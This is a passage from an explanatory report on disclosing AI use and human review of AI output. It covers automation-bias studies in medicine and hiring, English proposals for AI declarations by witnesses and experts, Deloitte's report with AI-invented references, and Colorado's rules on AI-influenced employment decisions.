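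These results show that AI-trained doctors did worse when the AI was wrong, but not how much of the gap came from believing its errors. No group worked without AI for comparison, and a doctor who spotted and ignored all three errors would still have received three fewer good recommendations than a doctor in the other group.

#### Biased recommendations with no false facts

Checking facts can't reveal a mistake that exists only in a pattern across many decisions. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues shows how this happens in hiring. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers chose work histories of about equal quality for the four qualified candidates.

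The table shows the results for well-paid jobs. The second column is the estimated chance that a participant picked both white candidates and one of the other two, rather than one white candidate and both of the others.

| How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|
| No AI | 49% |
| Neutral AI | 49% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 26% | 25% |
| 100% | 90% |
| 0% | 9% |

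Participants followed the bias almost exactly, though they resisted a little when it was total. A reviewer could read every recommended CV, correctly find each candidate qualified, and still reproduce the bias, which only someone who looked at the choices together would see.

The participants were members of the public, not recruiters, and the candidates were so similar that participants lost nothing by following the AI. People might resist more if the AI preferred someone clearly worse. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

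The result matters because human review is common in hiring. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected no one without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a person in the process doesn't deal with this kind of influence.

#### Errors that seem to have a source

The Commission's minimum requirement, fact-checking, usually means comparing claims with sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 46 doctors in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

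The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Much depended on whether they thought that at least one source supported the AI:

| | Source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong at first: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| AI wrong, doctor right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

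Checking the sources protected doctors well from the AI's errors when the sources clearly didn't support its answer. But when the sources seemed to support a wrong answer, most doctors gave up their own correct one. The study included only 48 cases in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and the researchers didn't control which sources looked convincing. Some doctors may have judged a source supportive because the AI's answer had already persuaded them.

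The published figures also imply that the AI alone was right on 168 (87.5%) of the 192 questions for which three doctors rated the sources. That is higher than the doctors' final accuracy, though their figure comes from a larger set of questions. So although the AI improved the doctors' answers, those answers may have been no more accurate than the AI's own. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result in a trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI helped doctors diagnose more accurately, but doctors with AI didn't clearly outperform AI alone. A reviewer may therefore provide accountability without making the work more accurate.

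#### Where review works better

Pathologists did much better in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the researchers' definition of harm from adopting its error. The pathologists were specialists who saw the same evidence as the AI. In another pathology study, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases.

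Human review also works well for transcription, where the reviewer can compare the text with what someone said. *For the record*, a review of voice software in healthcare, reports that human checking cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to catch, because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. An economist checking a commentary has the same difficulty if the AI has left out a statistic that contradicts the commentary's argument.

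Expertise makes reviewers less likely to accept AI errors, but it doesn't prevent them from doing so. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Few publishers would keep using a system that was wrong so often, but a reviewer who has seen months of good drafts may trust the next one in the same way.

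Better AI reduces the number of mistakes that reach readers even if reviewers don't improve. Suppose reviewers miss two-thirds of the drafts that contain a serious error. If 100 of 1,000 drafts contain one, about 67 flawed drafts get through. If better AI lowers that to 20, about 13 get through. The publisher could truthfully say in both cases that a person reviewed every draft, so readers can't tell from that statement how many errors remain.

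### What to disclose about the review

A publisher or employer could disclose facts about the human review even where the law requires no label. These facts would also help show whether a decision about a person received what Colorado calls "meaningful human review".

A disclosure could first say who reviewed the work. The Commission wants the public to be able to identify whoever holds editorial responsibility, but that can be a company, and readers can't tell from "published by the bank" whether an economist or an intern checked the forecast. The reviewer's role and relevant expertise would be more useful, and with those given, there would often be no need to publish an employee's name. The disclosure could also say whether the reviewer had the authority to reject the work.

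What the reviewer saw before the AI output also matters. A recruiter can notice that a summary omits a forklift licence only if she has read the CV. The disclosure should also mention whether she wrote the selection criteria or took them from the AI. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis both when it gave the first opinion and when it gave the second, so the trial provides no clear evidence that reviewers must always form their own view first. But recording their view first makes it possible to measure their contribution. Chanda and colleagues could count 110 corrected answers and 23 abandoned ones only because the doctors had answered before seeing the AI's advice. The economist could similarly write down her expected conclusion in one line before opening the draft.

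Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too quick to be thorough. A recruiter who approves 200 CV summaries in 20 minutes has spent an average of six seconds on each. Wilson and colleagues allowed about one minute per qualified CV to match real screening, and clinicians in a simulation described in *For the record* took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. A long review isn't necessarily careful, since the reviewer may leave a document open while doing something else. Still, the findings of *Stuck on Suggestions* suggest that time pressure made errors more severe, although it didn't make automation bias significantly more frequent.

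The rate at which reviewers overrule the AI is the most informative figure and the easiest to misread. Suppose an economist makes substantive changes to 10 of 200 drafts, or 5%. If those ten were the only drafts with serious errors, she caught them all. If 20 drafts had serious errors and she caught six, she missed 70% of them and changed four drafts that had none. The rate is 5% in both cases. A publisher that rewards a high rate would encourage pointless changes.

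To interpret the rate, the publisher needs to know what the reviewer missed. It could have a second expert recheck a random sample of approved drafts, or add drafts with known errors to the queue and remove them before publication. The random sample has to be fairly large. If the second expert finds no serious errors in 50 approved drafts, up to about 6% of all approved drafts could still contain one (at 95% confidence). For hiring, the employer would also need to compare selection rates across groups, because rechecking individual CVs would miss the kind of bias that Wilson and colleagues studied.

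A short disclosure for the market commentary could read: "AI drafted this text. An economist spent 35 minutes checking it against central bank data. Last year our reviewers changed the conclusion of 12 of 100 drafts. A second economist rechecked 50 approved drafts and found serious errors in two." Readers would learn that someone checked the commentary and that about one approved draft in 25 may still be seriously wrong. A bank with a worse record has little reason to publish it, since a genuine review already exempts its commentary from the label.

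## What should expert witnesses, consultants and advisers say about their use of AI?

Article 50(4) doesn't cover private advice, so what a client learns about an adviser's use of AI depends on the adviser's professional duties and their contract. Courts have a similar problem with expert witnesses, because judges rely on an expert's judgment and often can't check it.

At the end of October 2026, a working group of the Civil Justice Council, a public body that advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, published its final report on AI in court documents. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes the report's 15 recommendations. The recommendations will be binding only if the committee that writes the court rules adopts them.

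### Lawyers, witnesses and experts

The working group recommended different treatment for three kinds of author. The table compares its final position with the one in its interim report, the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), published for consultation in February.

| Author | February proposal | October recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer setting out a client's case or arguments | No declaration if a named lawyer takes professional responsibility | No declaration |
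| Witness of fact | A lawyer declares that AI did not generate the content of a trial statement, or rephrase it | The witness declares that AI did not generate or influence the substance of the statement |
| Expert witness | The expert explains every use of AI, apart from administrative ones, and names the tools | The expert declares any AI use that generated or influenced the substance of the report, in enough detail for others to test it |

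Administrative uses include spelling correction, transcription and formatting.

#### Why lawyers would declare nothing

A lawyer whose name is on a document is already responsible for it. If the document cites cases that don't exist, the court can criticise the lawyer publicly, order the lawyer to pay costs, or refer the matter to a regulator or even the police. In February the working group added that AI is becoming part of ordinary legal software, so lawyers may soon struggle to say when they used it, and that declarations could lead to more questions and delays.

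The group included representatives of the Law Society and the Bar Council, according to the Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, so a sceptic might think that lawyers had exempted themselves. Many experts have regulators too, so professional regulation can't fully explain the exemption. A stronger reason is that lawyers' documents mostly contain argument, whereas witnesses and experts provide evidence. A judge can look up a case that a lawyer cites, whether AI or a trainee found it, but can't look up what a witness remembers.

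Some courts elsewhere require lawyers to declare AI use. In the Northern District of Texas, lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI must disclose this on its first page. In New South Wales, lawyers who use AI for written submissions must verify in the text that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Australian rule is more useful to a judge because it requires someone to do checks that would catch an invented case. The English approach relies more on punishing lawyers afterwards, which works only if somebody notices the mistake.

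The group also rejected a general duty for lawyers to name their AI tools. In February it had worried that naming a tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

#### Why witnesses need their own words

The working group wants a declaration of AI use so that evidence stays in the witness's own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). People who responded to the consultation also worried that AI could reshape or embellish evidence. Suppose a witness tells her solicitor that a van was "going quite fast", and software that polishes her statement changes this to "travelling at excessive speed". She may sign it without noticing that she is now blaming the driver, and the driver's barrister can't tell whether she or the software chose the word "excessive".

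Solicitors usually draft witness statements, and they can reword what a witness said without AI. The rules for trial statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear many commercial disputes, allow a lawyer to do the drafting but require the content to come from a record of what the witness said. In February the group thought that using AI to improve the wording of the witness's account would appear to break those rules. A declaration that covered only AI use would not reveal that a solicitor, working without AI, had replaced the witness's own words with "excessive speed".

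The final recommendation differs from the February proposal in two ways. The witness makes the declaration instead of the lawyer, which makes sense if she used a chatbot at home before they first met. The declaration also covers whether AI influenced the statement, not only whether AI generated it. A lawyer who signs a statement, to summarise a case's history for instance, needs no declaration unless giving evidence as a witness of fact.

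The witness's declaration is almost a ban on using AI to rewrite a statement, because a witness who has done so can't honestly sign it. She can still use AI for transcription. Carolino (2026) explains in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that the declaration wouldn't rule out any particular tool.

#### Why experts would have to explain themselves

An expert may use AI for substantive work as long as the court can see what the AI did. Courts want an expert's opinion, and sound methods for reaching one may include software. A witness of fact reports what she saw or did, so there is no similar justification for AI contributing to the substance of her evidence.

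Carolino reports that the group wanted the expert rule for transparency and a level playing field. Suppose two engineers disagree about why a warehouse roof collapsed. One used AI to search 12,000 project documents, and the other read 500 chosen by hand. If the first engineer doesn't mention the AI, the second can't ask how the relevant documents were selected or run a similar search herself. The judge may also assume that the first engineer read all 12,000.

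Experts would have to disclose less under the October version than under the February one. An expert whose use of AI did not affect the substance would have nothing to declare, and would have to name the tool only in exceptional cases. This is sensible where the other side would learn little from the name. In the roof case, however, the second engineer may want to repeat the search, and to do so she needs to know the model, version and instructions the first engineer used.

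### What counts as influence?

Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' complaint that nobody knows what counts as "influencing" evidence. They fear it could include routine preparation and research. A witness might ask a chatbot to put her old emails in date order and discover that a meeting she remembered as being in May took place in March. Her statement now says March. The chatbot wrote none of the statement, but she might have given a different date without its help.

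The working group, quoted by Legal Futures, says the declaration focuses on "the result of such use, not on the use itself or the tool". A witness who uses a chatbot to correct her spelling therefore has nothing to declare, even though the same chatbot could have written the whole statement. But letting a word processor rewrite her account is a problem, even if she doesn't think of it as AI.

It doesn't settle the case of the emails, where the result did change. If she needn't disclose the AI because it only sorted the emails that corrected her memory, then an expert needn't disclose software that chose which 600 documents he read, even though that choice could determine his conclusion. In February the group found it hard to see why experts should always disclose AI research or AI searches of large document collections. Many of those uses probably would need disclosing under a test of influence.

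Like the writers Bhat interviewed, witnesses and experts may not notice that AI has influenced them. An expert is even less likely to notice the influence of a document that the software never showed him.

An expert who isn't sure whether a search influenced his opinion can describe the search in two sentences, which the other side can ignore if they don't matter. A witness of fact can't do this if the only declaration available is that AI had no influence. She has to decide whether it did, and if she wrongly declares that it didn't, she has made a false declaration to a court. The rule committee could reduce this risk by giving examples of what is allowed, such as using AI to find or sort a witness's own records, and what isn't, such as using it to suggest what she remembers. It could also let her describe a use she is unsure about instead of denying it.

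### Advice to experts not to wait

Shortly after the report came out, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge who helped lead the working group, told a conference of expert witnesses to start disclosing their use of AI now (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*). She warned that experts who fail to disclose AI's direct or indirect influence on their evidence could face searching questions in cross-examination. Her speech doesn't create a rule, but experts already owe the court duties of independence and transparency.

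She expects the declaration to explain the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. She also advises experts to raise AI with the solicitor when they accept the work, even if their instructions don't mention it. The solicitor can then object if the documents are confidential or contain personal data. By the time the report is finished, the expert may already have uploaded them.

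Smith described the main danger as the loss of the expert's independent judgment, and a recent family case shows the harm this can do. In *Cornwall Council v M*, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help produce a parenting assessment, assessments of relatives who might care for the children, and a later addendum. The judge found that AI had influenced a significant part of the work and could not give the evidence much weight. This left the family without a reliable assessment of who should bring up the children.

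Such cases may become more common. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey of 525 experts in which 20% had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. It also cites *Kohls v Ellison*, an American case in which an expert drafted a report with AI and accidentally gave the court false information.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Consultants rarely face cross-examination, so their mistakes can reach the client unchallenged. In 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in July, Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The Associated Press reported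 in October that Rudge had found up to 20 errors, including references to research that didn't exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte's revised version, published that October, removed these and disclosed for the first time that the firm had used a generative AI system from Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed.

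There is some reason to doubt that defence. Rudge pointed out that the revised version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not come from any particular source. A recommendation can still be right when the evidence for it is found afterwards, but the client had paid for conclusions drawn from evidence, and an invented footnote made it look as though that work had been done.

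If Deloitte had disclosed its AI use with the first draft, the department could have asked which parts the AI had worked on and who had checked them. It could also have looked up the 140 references, which would have taken about 12 hours at five minutes each and cost little compared with the fee. It could have delayed publication and withheld the last instalment until Deloitte corrected the errors. By October, the department could only recover some of its money.

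Deloitte's revised report described AI as a tool for the technical part of the review, where it helped compare the system's computer code with the rules the system was supposed to follow. Deloitte didn't say whether AI had produced the false references. If the first version had disclosed only this use of AI, the client would have had good reason to check the code analysis but little reason to check the footnotes. A statement about the references, such as "A consultant has opened every source cited in this report", would have been more useful, and Deloitte could not truthfully have made it about the first version.

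### When AI corrects the adviser

Disclosure may be harder for an adviser when AI caught her mistake, because she also has to admit the mistake. Two experiments from 2026 tested how clients react when they see AI catch an adviser's mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with an academic adviser. In half the scenarios, the student chose a course that wasn't allowed and the adviser didn't notice at first. She then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Everyone ended up with a valid timetable.

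The table shows how willing people were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| How the plan was checked | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser used a rule book | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser asked the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
| AI checked automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Mistakes significantly reduced trust in the adviser and willingness to return, even though they did no harm. The study found no significant difference between the three methods, although the fall looked smaller when AI was involved. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

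People trusted the AI about as much when it had corrected a mistake as when there had been none to correct. Trust in the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three questions. One limitation is that the AI was always right, which gave participants little basis for judging it.

In a follow-up, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment to medicine, where mistakes matter more. Their 166 participants watched a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot and imagined being the patient. In some versions, the technician twice lost sight of the vein or produced a poor image, then corrected the problem using a reference book or an AI system. The scan succeeded in every version.

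The researchers then combined both data sets, which covered 323 people. Mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, with no sign that the penalty differed between advising and medicine. Among people who saw an AI, the expert's mistakes had no significant effect on trust in the AI or in the team.

How the AI was used affected ratings of expertise more in medicine than in academic advising. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically, 4.99 when he asked it for help, and 4.61 when he used only the reference book. These figures average the scans with and without mistakes. In academic advising, the three ratings were almost the same. The difference in stakes may explain this, but the studies also differed in format. The medical study used a video with a spoken AI voice, while the advising study used screenshots and messages.

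The medical result is a little troubling because the technician's own skill was the same in all three versions. A patient who sees him working under automatic supervision may credit him with the AI's reliability and then trust him too much when the system is off. In both studies, people also lost confidence in an expert over a mistake that the process had caught, although a client mostly needs to know how often mistakes get through.

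Suppose one adviser makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 cases, and her AI catches nine of them. Another adviser works alone and makes a mistake in five of every 100 cases, and nobody catches them. The first gives clients wrong advice in one case out of 100 and the second in five, yet the first looks worse because only her clients see corrections.

An adviser who discloses that she corrected an AI's mistake may therefore lose trust, as people who disclose AI use generally do, without increasing trust in the AI. That gives her a reason to keep quiet. However, participants in the experiments saw the mistakes happen, and people might react less strongly to a written note. She could also use the note to state how many errors remain after checking, a figure the experiments left out.

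### The Canadian case for proportionate disclosure

If every minor use of AI required a declaration, clients might stop reading the declarations. The Canadian Bar Association made a related argument in October 2026, in its response to a federal consultation on AI transparency. According to CBA National Magazine's *Advancing AI transparency* (2026), the association wants disclosure to depend on whether AI materially affects people's ability to trust what they see, not merely on whether AI is present. It also prefers labels with several tiers to a single "contains AI" tag.

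The association would require disclosure of AI-generated content only where people would reasonably take the content as authentic. It would not require a label where AI helped to produce something without changing what it represents. These proposals concern AI content in general, but the idea of "what the content represents" fits expert reports well.

By signing a report, an expert represents that a qualified person examined the evidence and reached the opinion in it. That remains true if AI corrects the grammar, but it is false if AI reaches the opinion, even if the opinion is correct. Deloitte's footnotes implied that someone had found support for a claim in a real source, but some of the sources were invented. On this reading, the Canadian and English tests would often give the same answer for experts, since AI that influences the substance of an opinion will usually affect how far others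 can trust it.

An expert might believe that a careful AI search made his report more trustworthy and conclude that he had nothing to disclose, but the opposing expert would still want to know about it. This is the weak point of any test of materiality, because the person who decides what is material may lose trust by disclosing it.

The association also wants people to know when they are dealing with AI instead of a person, particularly in medical, financial, legal and employment matters. Such a rule would entitle a client to know if a chatbot answered the questions he sent to his financial adviser, however good the answers were.

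### A model statement

The engineer in the roof case used AI for two tasks that an opponent would want to examine. It searched the project documents, and later it argued against his conclusion. A statement in his report could read:

> I used an AI system to search 12,000 typed project documents, with the agreement of my instructing solicitors. I read all 600 documents it marked as relevant, and 420 were. I also read a random sample of 300 of the 11,400 it rejected and found three relevant ones, so it may have missed about 110. I read the handwritten site notes myself because the system often misreads handwriting. I concluded from my inspection and calculations that a blocked drain caused the collapse. I then asked the system for the best case against this. Its answer was that the steel beams were too small. I checked them against the drawings and rejected that explanation, but I now rely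 less on the maintenance log than I did in my first draft. I wrote this report and have read every source it cites. My first draft, the search instructions, the system's version number and its full answers are available to the other parties.

The first paragraph lets the opposing engineer test the search. Only three of the 300 sampled documents were relevant, but at that 1% rate the 11,400 rejected files would include 114 relevant ones. The system therefore probably found about 420 of 534 relevant documents, or 79%. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 56% to 95%. If one missing document could change the conclusion, she can ask for the list of rejected files and search it herself.

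The second paragraph discloses an influence that a reader could not detect from the report's wording. AI changed how much weight the engineer gave to one piece of evidence, though it didn't supply the conclusion. His first draft is useful because it shows what he thought before he consulted the system. The opposing barrister can ask why he changed his mind about the maintenance log, and whether he gave the steel beams enough attention.

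The engineer can write a statement like this in perhaps an hour if he kept records as he worked, but it may be impossible if he didn't. The statement also depends on his honesty, as his other evidence does, but in court an opponent has the motive and the means to look for gaps in it.

A consultant's client has no opposing expert to question the work, so the client needs the statement before accepting the work and paying the final bill. The statement can be much shorter for smaller advice. A financial adviser who used AI to narrow down funds could write: "Software chose five funds from 300 by cost and past returns. I read the documents for those five and recommend two. I did not review the other 295." A client who cares more about avoiding oil companies than about cost would see at once that the software had used the wrong criteria.

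## When must a person be told that AI influenced a decision about them?

A rejected job applicant usually can't tell whether software influenced the decision. Colorado, California and the European Union each give her some right to find out, depending on how much the AI contributed. Colorado's applies when an AI output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, while California's applies only when nobody has properly reviewed the output. EU data protection law gives her special rights when software effectively makes the decision, and from December 2027 the EU's AI Act will also require notice even when software only assists.

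### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, on 14 May 2026. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect and applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. According to Byte Back (2026), a blog by the law firm Husch Blackwell, the act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

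The act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) as software that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. An employer has duties under the act only if that output "materially influences" the decision. Under the definition quoted in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), the output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than a minor one) and must affect the outcome, either by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering" how someone makes the decision.

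An output can meet the first condition without clearly meeting the second. For example, if an employer rejects everyone without a forklift licence, an applicant without one would fail whatever their score, even though the recruiter may take the scores seriously. The words about altering how the decision is made complicate this. If software chose which 20 of the 200 CVs the recruiter read, it altered the process even for applicants she would have rejected after reading their CVs. The test is therefore broader than whether the result would have been different without AI.

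The act excludes tools that people use "solely" to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This leaves a gap, because even a summary with no score or recommendation can lead an employer not to interview an applicant. The word "solely" limits the gap. In August 2026, the department proposed treating any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" by the software as an inference, which can count as influence. A tool that adds a verdict on how well the applicant suits the job is probably doing more than summarising, so an employer that wants to rely on the exclusion should have the tool omit the verdict.

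### What a rejected applicant receives

The act requires one notice before the employer uses the software and a fuller one after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection. The applicant can then ask for more. The deadlines below include those in the rules that Colorado's attorney general adopted in November, as reported in Staney's (2026) recruitment newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*.

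| When | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Before using the software | Give a clear notice that it uses or will use ADMT, and explain how to learn more |
| Within 30 days of the rejection | Describe the decision, the software's role and the applicant's rights |
| Within 15 days of a request for more information | Provide it |
| Within 10 days of a request for human review | Confirm that it has received the request |
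| Within 45 days of the same request | Finish the review |

The first notice can be short and general. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the Colorado and California rules in *A view from DC* and explains that a prominent public notice is enough if people can easily find it where they deal with the employer. A paragraph on the job application page would probably be enough.

The second notice is about the individual. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, which the department has since revised, the employer would have to give the main reasons for the rejection, and "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. If a reason was an inference about the applicant, the employer would have to state the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score that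 was a main reason and any fact that led to automatic rejection.

Under the August draft, an employer that rejected someone because their application was incomplete would also have to tell them what was missing. Suppose the software rejected 31 of the 200 applicants for the vacancy because their CVs didn't mention the right to work in the country. Those applicants would learn that adding one line might have changed the result.

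For the applicant in 21st place, a notice that followed the draft might read: "Software scored your application 73 out of 100 and ranked it 21st of 200. A recruiter read the first 20 applications and did not open yours. The main reasons for your score were two years of relevant experience and no forklift licence." If she has a licence, she can see that her score was based partly on a mistake.

She could ask the employer to correct the record of her licence but not the score, because the right to correct covers facts and, according to Zweifel-Keegan, excludes opinions, predictions and scores. Under the August draft, she could then ask the employer to repeat the decision with the corrected facts. The job may be filled by then. If the notice arrives on day 30 and she asks for a review on day 35, the employer has until day 80 to finish it. The August draft would have required employers to suspend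 a rejection during the review "where possible", but that may not be possible once someone else has accepted the job.

#### What the employer must be able to explain

Under the August draft, an employer would break the law if it couldn't explain how the software influenced the decision or used the applicant's data, so not knowing wouldn't excuse it from the second notice. Explaining a language model's influence is difficult because the explanations it generates may not reflect how it produced its output. An employer that copied one into the notice could mislead the applicant. Software that adds up points for fixed criteria would be easier to explain accurately.

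#### Human review

The act entitles the applicant to "meaningful human review" of the rejection only to the extent that such a review is commercially reasonable. The August draft listed factors to weigh, including the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the cost of the review and the employer's capacity. It presumed that a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible loss of a basic need, such as housing. A rejected job applicant would seldom benefit from that presumption, though the employer would still have to prove that a review was unreasonable.

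The draft required a reviewer who hadn't made the original decision, understood the subject, had relevant training and could overturn the result without fear of retaliation. Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. This removes one source of error, since reviewers who see AI output often miss its mistakes.

The review might still be narrower than an applicant expects. In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software rejects a customer's credit card application. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the shop's threshold. The draft counted this as a complete review, with no need to look at the rest of the customer's finances. By analogy, an employer might check only that the software ranked an applicant 21st and that the cut-off was 20. An applicant who thinks the software overlooked something should say what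 it was and send evidence, because the draft linked the type of review to the reason for the request.

### The two standards proposed in August

The act leaves "de minimis" undefined, and the attorney general's staff asked the public to choose between two meanings:

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an AI output is de minimis | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
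| If other factors mattered more | The output can still count as influence | The output may not count, if the others mattered significantly more |
| Evidence that could help the employer | The decision-maker recorded a view before seeing the output, never saw it, or decided against it | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, understood it and had authority to decide |

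Byte Back thinks that employers could more easily escape the act under Standard 2. The difference matters most in close cases. Suppose an employer combines an AI score, worth 20%, with an interview score, worth 80%, and hires from among candidates with at least 75 points. One candidate gets 80 for her interview and 40 from the software:

0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 80 = 8 + 64 = 72

She misses the threshold by three points. An AI score of 55 or more would have let her pass, so the software's score changed the result. Under Standard 1, her employer would find it hard to call the score trivial. Under Standard 2, it could argue that the score was de minimis because the interview counted four times as much. If that argument succeeded, she would have no right to the notice.

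Standard 1 has the opposite weakness. A recruiter who spends an hour on each candidate and glances at an AI score might have to treat the score as an influence, because she can't show that its effect was trivial. Employers would then send notices about AI that hardly mattered.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) confirms that the department adopted Standard 2 and welcomes the choice.

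### Does agreement show influence?

The August and October drafts both presumed that AI output had influenced a decision if the output concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. The August draft also covered output that someone used to screen what the decision-maker saw. An employer could rebut the presumption with evidence. *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, concluded that the presumption in the August draft would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top.

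Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. The presumption covers a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software, which happens more often as both become more accurate. He adds that employers have less reason to pay for careful review if it leaves them in the same position as employers who approve the software's output without checking it.

An example supports the first part of his objection. Suppose a recruiter reads all 200 CVs and chooses 20. She then looks at the software's top 20, finds that ten names are the same, and keeps her list unchanged. Of the 180 people she rejected, 170 were also outside the software's top 20. Under the October draft, the presumption would cover those 170 rejections, or 94% of the total, even though the software influenced none of them. If she had copied the software's list, all 180 would have matched.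 Because rejections will nearly always agree when most applicants are unsuccessful, agreement does little to distinguish an independent recruiter from one who follows the software.

The objection is a weaker argument against having any presumption at all. A presumption only determines who must produce evidence. The employer knows which CVs the recruiter opened and when, while the applicant sees only a rejection. Without a presumption, the attorney general would have to prove what the recruiter was thinking. The independent recruiter in the example could answer with her notes on 200 CVs, which a recruiter who copied the list would not have. Careful review therefore still helps an employer under the draft, if someone keeps a record of it.

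Crenshaw wanted the department to replace the condition about agreement with a test of whether the decision-maker understood the subject, reviewed other information and could reject the output. He also wanted the department to confirm that simple cut-off rules set by people are not ADMT. That would matter in hiring, because a rule such as "reject anyone with less than three years' experience" can remove more applicants than a ranking.

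#### The case for stronger rules

In comments submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, the privacy advocacy group EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step but warned that companies could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC lawyer Kara Williams told the public hearing on 26 October that many of the draft rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

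The candidate who missed the threshold by three points shows how this could happen under Standard 2. Another problem is that employers decide for themselves whether software materially influenced a rejection. If an employer decides it did not, the applicant gets no 30-day notice. She then has no particular reason to complain, and the attorney general has no complaint to investigate. A presumption corrects this only if employers apply it honestly.

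### The rules adopted in November

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026, but Staney reported on 3 December that they were not yet final. The wording he quotes presumes that software influenced a decision when it produces "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision.

The wording he quotes no longer requires the decision to agree with the output. Instead, disagreement is part of the evidence an employer can use to rebut the presumption. The Chamber thus seems to have removed the condition it disliked, but doing so broadened the presumption. In the example of the independent recruiter, the presumption would now cover all 180 rejections instead of 170, and the employer would have extra evidence to rebut it for the ten people she rejected against the software's advice.

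This change resolves the logical objection about correlation, since the rule no longer treats a match as evidence of influence. The rule is now based on the assumption that people are influenced by what they see. The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues provides some support for that assumption.

In a hiring example from the rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each one's AI score. The rules still presume that the score influenced the decision, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the first name on a ranked list and looks at nothing else cannot rebut it.

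The rebuttal evidence resembles August's Standard 2. It can show that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. A recruiter who claims to have reviewed 200 CVs in 20 minutes would struggle to show they had enough time. Fisher Phillips, quoted by Staney, warns that "a human made the final call" isn't a rebuttal by itself.

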